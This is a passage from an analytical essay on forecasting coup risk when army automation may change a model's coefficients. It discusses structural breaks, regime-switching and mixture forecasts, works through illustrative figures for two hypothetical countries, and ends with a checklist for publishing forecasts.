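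The effect of growth is again the coefficient most likely to survive. Its size is also more likely to hold in this model, because growth's effect on the benefit of a coup doesn't depend on how many soldiers a plot needs. The effects of income and democracy on the benefit are much less likely to hold, since rulers and governments can change what they offer as technology changes what they need. The distribution of regime strength is the least likely to hold, because if some countries automate and others don't, regimes will differ more than they used to, and the old mean and standard deviation won't describe either group.

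The game also leaves out the people who might matter most, because it assumes so many potential participants that no single one affects the outcome. That assumption is reasonable for an army of 100,000, but not for a force that two officials can switch on. It would make more sense to ask what each official wants and whether either could act alone. The coup record provides little evidence on either question, because the model's estimates come from attempts in which large numbers of people had to decide whether to take part.

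## Making a forecast when the coefficients may have changed

A forecaster may have to publish a probability long before anyone can tell whether the coefficients have changed. Economists have the same problem when they forecast interest rates, wages and output, and they have several ways to deal with it. Most of these work best when the change has already happened or resembles earlier ones, but automating an army meets neither condition in most countries.

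### Keeping the old model or discounting old data

If the coefficients have barely moved, the forecaster should keep the old model. This can be sensible even after a known change. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that the best forecast sometimes uses data from before a break, because the extra data can reduce random error by more than the bias they add.

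Suppose the yearly coup risk in ten similar countries fell from 8% to 6% five years ago. An estimate from the last five years uses only 50 country-years, with about three coups, and its typical (root-mean-square) error is 3.4 percentage points. Adding the twenty years before the fall biases the estimate upwards by 1.6 points but cuts the typical error to 2.3. If the old risk had been 12% instead of 8%, adding those years would raise the typical error to 5.2 points. A model that includes the older data is therefore more accurate than one using only recent data after a small change, but less accurate after a large one. Its published standard errors leave out this bias because they are calculated as if the risk had not changed.

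Discounting is a compromise that gives older years less weight. If each year's weight is 5% lower than the next year's, a long record carries about as much weight in total as 20 years at full weight. This helps when behaviour drifts slowly, but it does little to account for automation, because the coups of 2021 depended on human soldiers, as those of 1961 did.

### Correcting the constant after errors

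Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, worked out when it helps to adjust the constant after a run of errors, as Lucas's forecasters did. If the constant has shifted from $\tau$ to $\tau^*$, the model's latest error is

$$e_T = (\tau^* - \tau) + \nu_T$$

where $\nu_T$ is that period's random shock. Adding $e_T$ to every later forecast removes the bias, provided the shift came before the forecast and affected only the constant. But it also carries one period's shock into every later forecast, which at least doubles the variance of the forecast errors.

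Clements and Hendry tested such corrections on a model of British wages, prices and unemployment, estimated on data up to the end of 1979. The table shows the model's approximate percentage errors in forecasting earnings three years ahead. The last column, which is not in their paper, combines the other two.

| Correction to the constant | Average error | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
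| None | −8.9 | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| Latest error | −3.2 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| Average of the latest four errors | −4.1 | 8.0 | 9.0 |

Correcting by the latest error removed most of the bias but made the forecasts worse overall. Correcting by the average of four errors helped slightly at three years and considerably at one year, where it cut the typical error from 5.2% to 3.2%.

A single country's latest error is useless for correcting a coup forecast. Suppose a model gives a country a 6% risk in both years. If there is no coup in the first year, the error is −6 points, and adding it to the next forecast gives 0%. If there is a coup, the error is +94 points, and the next forecast becomes 100%. The forecaster therefore has to pool errors across many countries and years. For example, Ward and Beger's probabilities for 2017 added up to about five attempts. If the actual number averaged three a year for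 a decade, lowering the constant by about 0.5 on the log-odds scale would roughly correct the total. But this would cut the forecast by about 40% in nearly every country, including any where a general had just gained command of an automated guard.

### Coefficients that switch between states

Changing the constant at some date can put forecasts back on track, but it doesn't explain how the change came about or whether another will follow. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, modelled such changes as random shifts between states that the researcher never observes directly. A coup model of this kind would have regime-dependent coefficients, meaning coefficients that take different values in different states:

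$$I_{ct} = \beta_{0,s} + \beta_{1,s}\,x_{1,c,t-1} + \dots, \qquad \Pr(s_t = j \mid s_{t-1} = i) = p_{ij}$$

Here $s$ is the state and $p_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. After each new observation, Bayes' rule updates the probability of each state, and the forecast averages over the states using these probabilities as weights.

The method works well for American recessions. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) reports that in officially dated expansions the economy grew by 4.5% a year on average and had a 95% chance of still expanding in the next quarter. A two-state model that used only output data, without the official dates, gave very similar figures.

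Recessions recur, so economic data contain many examples of both recession and expansion. Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, warns that when there are few switches, it is hard to estimate what makes them more or less likely. The coup record has no switch from a human army to an automated one. If a researcher fitted two states to it, they might turn out to be the Cold War and the years since. The forecast would then allow for a return to the Cold War state, but not for a switch to an automated army.

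A forecaster can also mistake a change in the size of the shocks for a change in behaviour. Sims and Zha (2005), in *Were There Regime Switches in U.S. Monetary Policy?*, compared many switching models on American data since 1959. In the best-fitting model, all the coefficients stayed fixed and only the variances of the shocks changed. When they required the central bank's coefficients to change, they found three main regimes, but the differences between them were too small to explain the rise and fall of inflation in the 1970s and 1980s.

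Sims and Zha also ran simulations that support reporting a range. When they applied the most likely coefficients for Greenspan-era policy to 1961–1987, simulated inflation stayed very close to actual inflation. When they drew coefficients from the whole range of plausible values, the policies differed more. The policy they associate with the 1970s carried a risk, absent under the Greenspan policy, that inflation would not come down at all in the 1980s. A forecaster who looked only at the most likely coefficients would have missed that risk. The same mistake could be serious in coup forecasting, because coups are rare.

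### Breaks drawn from the pattern of past breaks

Researchers often date past breaks and treat them as fixed events, which leaves forecasters with no rule for the next one. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, supply a rule by treating the coefficients of each period $j$ between breaks as a draw from a common distribution:

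$$\beta_j \sim N(b_0,\; B_0)$$

Here $b_0$ is the average across periods and $B_0$ measures how much the periods differ. If past periods were much alike, the next one will probably resemble them. The lengths of past periods indicate how soon the current one may end. The forecast averages over no new break, one break or several, with less weight on "no break" at longer horizons.

They applied the method to the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. They found six breaks between 1947 and 1997 and then forecast the next sixty months.

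| Method | Typical forecast error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| All past data, weighted equally | 2.06 |
| Only the last five years | 2.00 |
| Discounted old data | 2.04 |
| Allowing for new breaks | 1.36 |

Discounting barely reduced the forecast error, while allowing for new breaks cut it by about a third. But all sixty forecasts started from December 1997, and there was probably a break around the end of 2000, so the improvement comes from one episode that happened to favour allowing for breaks.

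A coup forecaster would have perhaps two or three past breaks to learn from, all of them in human armies. Suppose the coefficient on regime age had been −0.005, −0.006 and −0.008 in three past periods (invented values). If the forecaster treats the spread of those three numbers as the true spread, the chance that the next period's coefficient is zero or positive is about 1 in 60,000. If the forecaster allows for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only three numbers, the chance rises to about 3.5%. The data are the same, so the answer depends almost entirely on the statistical assumption. Neither calculation includes the effect of automation, which is the reason to expect an unusually large change.

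### Why an AI-adoption variable does not solve the problem

It may seem easier to measure automation and add it to the regression. Let $a$ be the share of the armed force near the capital that can act without human consent. The equation becomes

$$I = \beta_0 + \beta x + \gamma a + \delta\,(a \times x)$$

where $\gamma$ is the effect of automation on the level of risk and $\delta$ is its effect on the coefficient of $x$. The Lucas critique is mainly about $\delta$. In the coup record, $a$ is practically zero in every country and year, so the terms containing it vanish and every value of $\gamma$ and $\delta$ fits equally well.

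The first automated states may not help much either. If they go twenty country-years without a coup, the value of $\gamma$ that makes this record most probable is minus infinity, because it gives automated states no risk. But if the countries resemble Country B, the rich old democracy with a 0.06% risk, a record without coups was almost certain whether or not automation lowered their risk.

A researcher would need about eight coups in automated states to distinguish a doubling of the risk from no change. Observing that many would take about 65 country-years at double Country A's 6.2% risk, and more than 6,000 at double Country B's. These figures are for estimating $\gamma$ alone, and estimating a separate $\delta$ for income, regime age and democracy would take many more coups.

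The effect may not follow a straight line either. Hamilton describes a smooth-transition model in which the coefficients move from one set of values to another as a measured variable passes a threshold. With automation as that variable, the coefficients would be

$$\beta(a) = [1 - G(a)]\,\beta_{\text{human}} + G(a)\,\beta_{\text{automated}}, \qquad G(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa(a - c)}}$$

where $c$ is the threshold and $\kappa$ sets how abrupt the change is. This describes the possibility that automation matters little until a plotter needs almost nobody. But to estimate $c$, $\kappa$ and $\beta_{\text{automated}}$, a researcher needs coups on both sides of the threshold.

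Researchers could estimate a coefficient for a substitute that does vary, such as spending on AI or the number of surveillance systems. But that coefficient would partly reflect income, and would combine the effects of AI that assists officials with those of AI that replaces them. The direction of the effect also depends on who commands the machines, so a single coefficient could be near zero even if the effect were large in every country.

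An adoption variable is still worth collecting because it can show which countries have moved away from the conditions under which the old coefficients were estimated. The forecaster has to get the new coefficients from another source.

### A forecast that mixes two states

The following method makes the missing information explicit. The calculation and its inputs are an illustration, not anyone's published forecast. Let $w$ be the probability that a country is in a new state where the old coefficients no longer hold. Then

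$$P = (1 - w)\,P_{\text{old}} + w\,P_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose the probability $w$ that the coefficients have changed is 10%. Country B has a risk of 0.06% under the old coefficients and, by assumption, 1% under the new ones. The forecast is 0.9 × 0.06% + 0.1 × 1% ≈ 0.15%, about two and a half times the old figure. About two thirds of the forecast comes from the case where the coefficients have changed, for which there are no coup data.

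Country A, with its low income and five-year-old regime, has a coup risk of 6.2% under the old coefficients and an assumed 10% under the new ones. With a 10% weight on the new coefficients, its forecast is about 6.6%, and 85% of that comes from the coup record. The same weight raises Country A's forecast by about a fifteenth and Country B's by more than 150%.

| Weight on the new state | Country B, new rate 0.3% | Country B, new rate 1% | Country B, new rate 3% | Country A, new rate 3% | Country A, new rate 10% | Country A, new rate 20% |
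|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.21% | 6.0% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 0.08% | 0.15% | 0.35% | 5.9% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| 25% | 0.12% | 0.30% | 0.80% | 5.4% | 7.2% | 9.7% |

Country A's forecast stays between 5.4% and 9.7% throughout the table, so a forecaster who is unsure about automation can still say something useful about it. Country B's forecast varies by a factor of eleven, and its possible errors are lopsided. Putting a 10% weight on a perfectly safe new state would lower the forecast only from 0.06% to 0.054%, so even a modest chance of a much higher risk outweighs an equal chance of complete safety.

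For Country B, publishing the range of 0.06% to 1% together with the weight on the new state and the mixed forecast is more useful than publishing the range alone. The range reflects how little anyone knows, but readers can't tell from it which end to plan for. With all three, readers who would give the new state a weight of 3% or 30% can recalculate the mixed forecast.

The weight should grow with the forecast horizon, as it does in the method of Pesaran and colleagues. If Country B has a 2% chance each year of entering the new state and would stay there, the weight is about 10% in the fifth year and 18% in the tenth. The chance of at least one coup over ten years is then about 1.5%, compared with 0.6% under the old coefficients.

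A forecaster should say where the new rate comes from. The 1% for Country B is what the old equation gives if the country's 150-year-old regime is entered as five years old. This represents a country that keeps its wealth and its elections but loses whatever protection its army's long habits gave it. The 10% for Country A is a guess.

A structural model is another possible source for the new rates. In the version of the participation game where plotters weigh the odds, giving them an automated force lowered the benefit they required by 0.39 on the model's scale. Raising each country's sum by 0.39 gives new rates of about 0.22% for Country B and 12.5% for Country A. Giving these rates a 10% weight produces forecasts of 0.08% for Country B and 6.8% for Country A. Changing the source nearly halves Country B's forecast but hardly affects Country A's.

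### A checklist for a published forecast

A published forecast should state the five things below. The last column fills them in for Country B.

| Item | What to state | Entry for Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The event, the dataset and its edition, and the period | An event the Cline Center would list within one year, including foiled conspiracies and power grabs by the incumbent |
| Coefficients assumed invariant | Which ones, to what change, and why | Growth keeps its effect if machines replace guards, because people still resent hard times. Regime age may not. |
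| Weight on change | The number, the horizon and the evidence behind it | 10% for one year, a judgement based on who can command automated units near the capital |
| Source of the new rate | Data, a structural model, an analogy or a guess | 1%, by analogy with a five-year-old regime; no data from automated states |
| Observations that would revise it | What would raise or lower each number, and by roughly how much | A contract to automate the palace guard would raise the weight. A verified rule that activation needs four of five keyholders would lower the new rate. |

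The definition of the outcome can affect the forecast as much as automation does. Beger and colleagues compared their outcome, irregular changes of leader, with Powell and Thyne's coups. Between March 2001 and December 2013 there were 40 irregular changes and 16 coups. All the coups also counted as irregular changes except Togo in 2005, where the military installed a dead president's son. Using a typical probability of irregular change as the probability of a successful coup would therefore overstate the risk by a factor of about 2.5. The 10% weight raised Country B's forecast by the same factor.

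The forecaster should work out in advance how much each possible observation would change the weight on the new state. By Bayes' rule, a coup in Country B would raise that weight from 10% to 65%, because a coup there is about 17 times as likely under the new coefficients as under the old ones. A coup in Country A would raise it only to 15%, because coups are fairly common there in either state.

Evidence about the machines and their command can arrive much sooner than a coup. If an investigation found a contract that was four times as likely to exist in the new state as in the old, the weight for Country B would rise from 10% to 31% and the forecast from 0.15% to 0.35%. The factor of four is also a judgement, but readers can examine it and disagree.

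### Common errors

Years without a coup are weak evidence that the coefficients are stable. For Country B, ten quiet years would lower the weight on the new state only from 10% to 9.2%, because ten years usually pass without a coup even when the yearly risk is 1%. As calculated earlier, a tenfold rise in risk across ten such countries would probably go unnoticed for five years.

The opposite error is to treat a possible break as proof of high risk, even though a break can also lower the risk. A forecaster who published 1% for Country B because its coefficients might have changed would ignore the 90% chance that they had not, and the published figure would be more than six times the mixed forecast.

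Another error is to average the weighted sums inside the probit and then convert the result, instead of averaging the probabilities themselves. This would give Country B a forecast of 0.08% instead of 0.15%. The curve bends sharply at low probabilities, so averaging the sums leaves out much of the risk from the less likely state. The two probabilities must also refer to the same event. Combining an old rate for attempts to remove the president with a new rate that includes power grabs by the president would make automation look more dangerous even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

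The confidence interval that a forecaster's software prints covers only uncertainty about the old coefficients, so placing it around a mixed forecast wrongly implies that the weight and the new rate are known exactly.

A good forecasting record does not show that the theory behind a model's coefficients is right, and Bowlsby and colleagues caution against treating it as evidence for a particular mechanism. A model could have ranked countries well for thirty years under any of the earlier explanations for why old regimes have fewer coups, so a forecaster cannot use its accuracy to choose among them.
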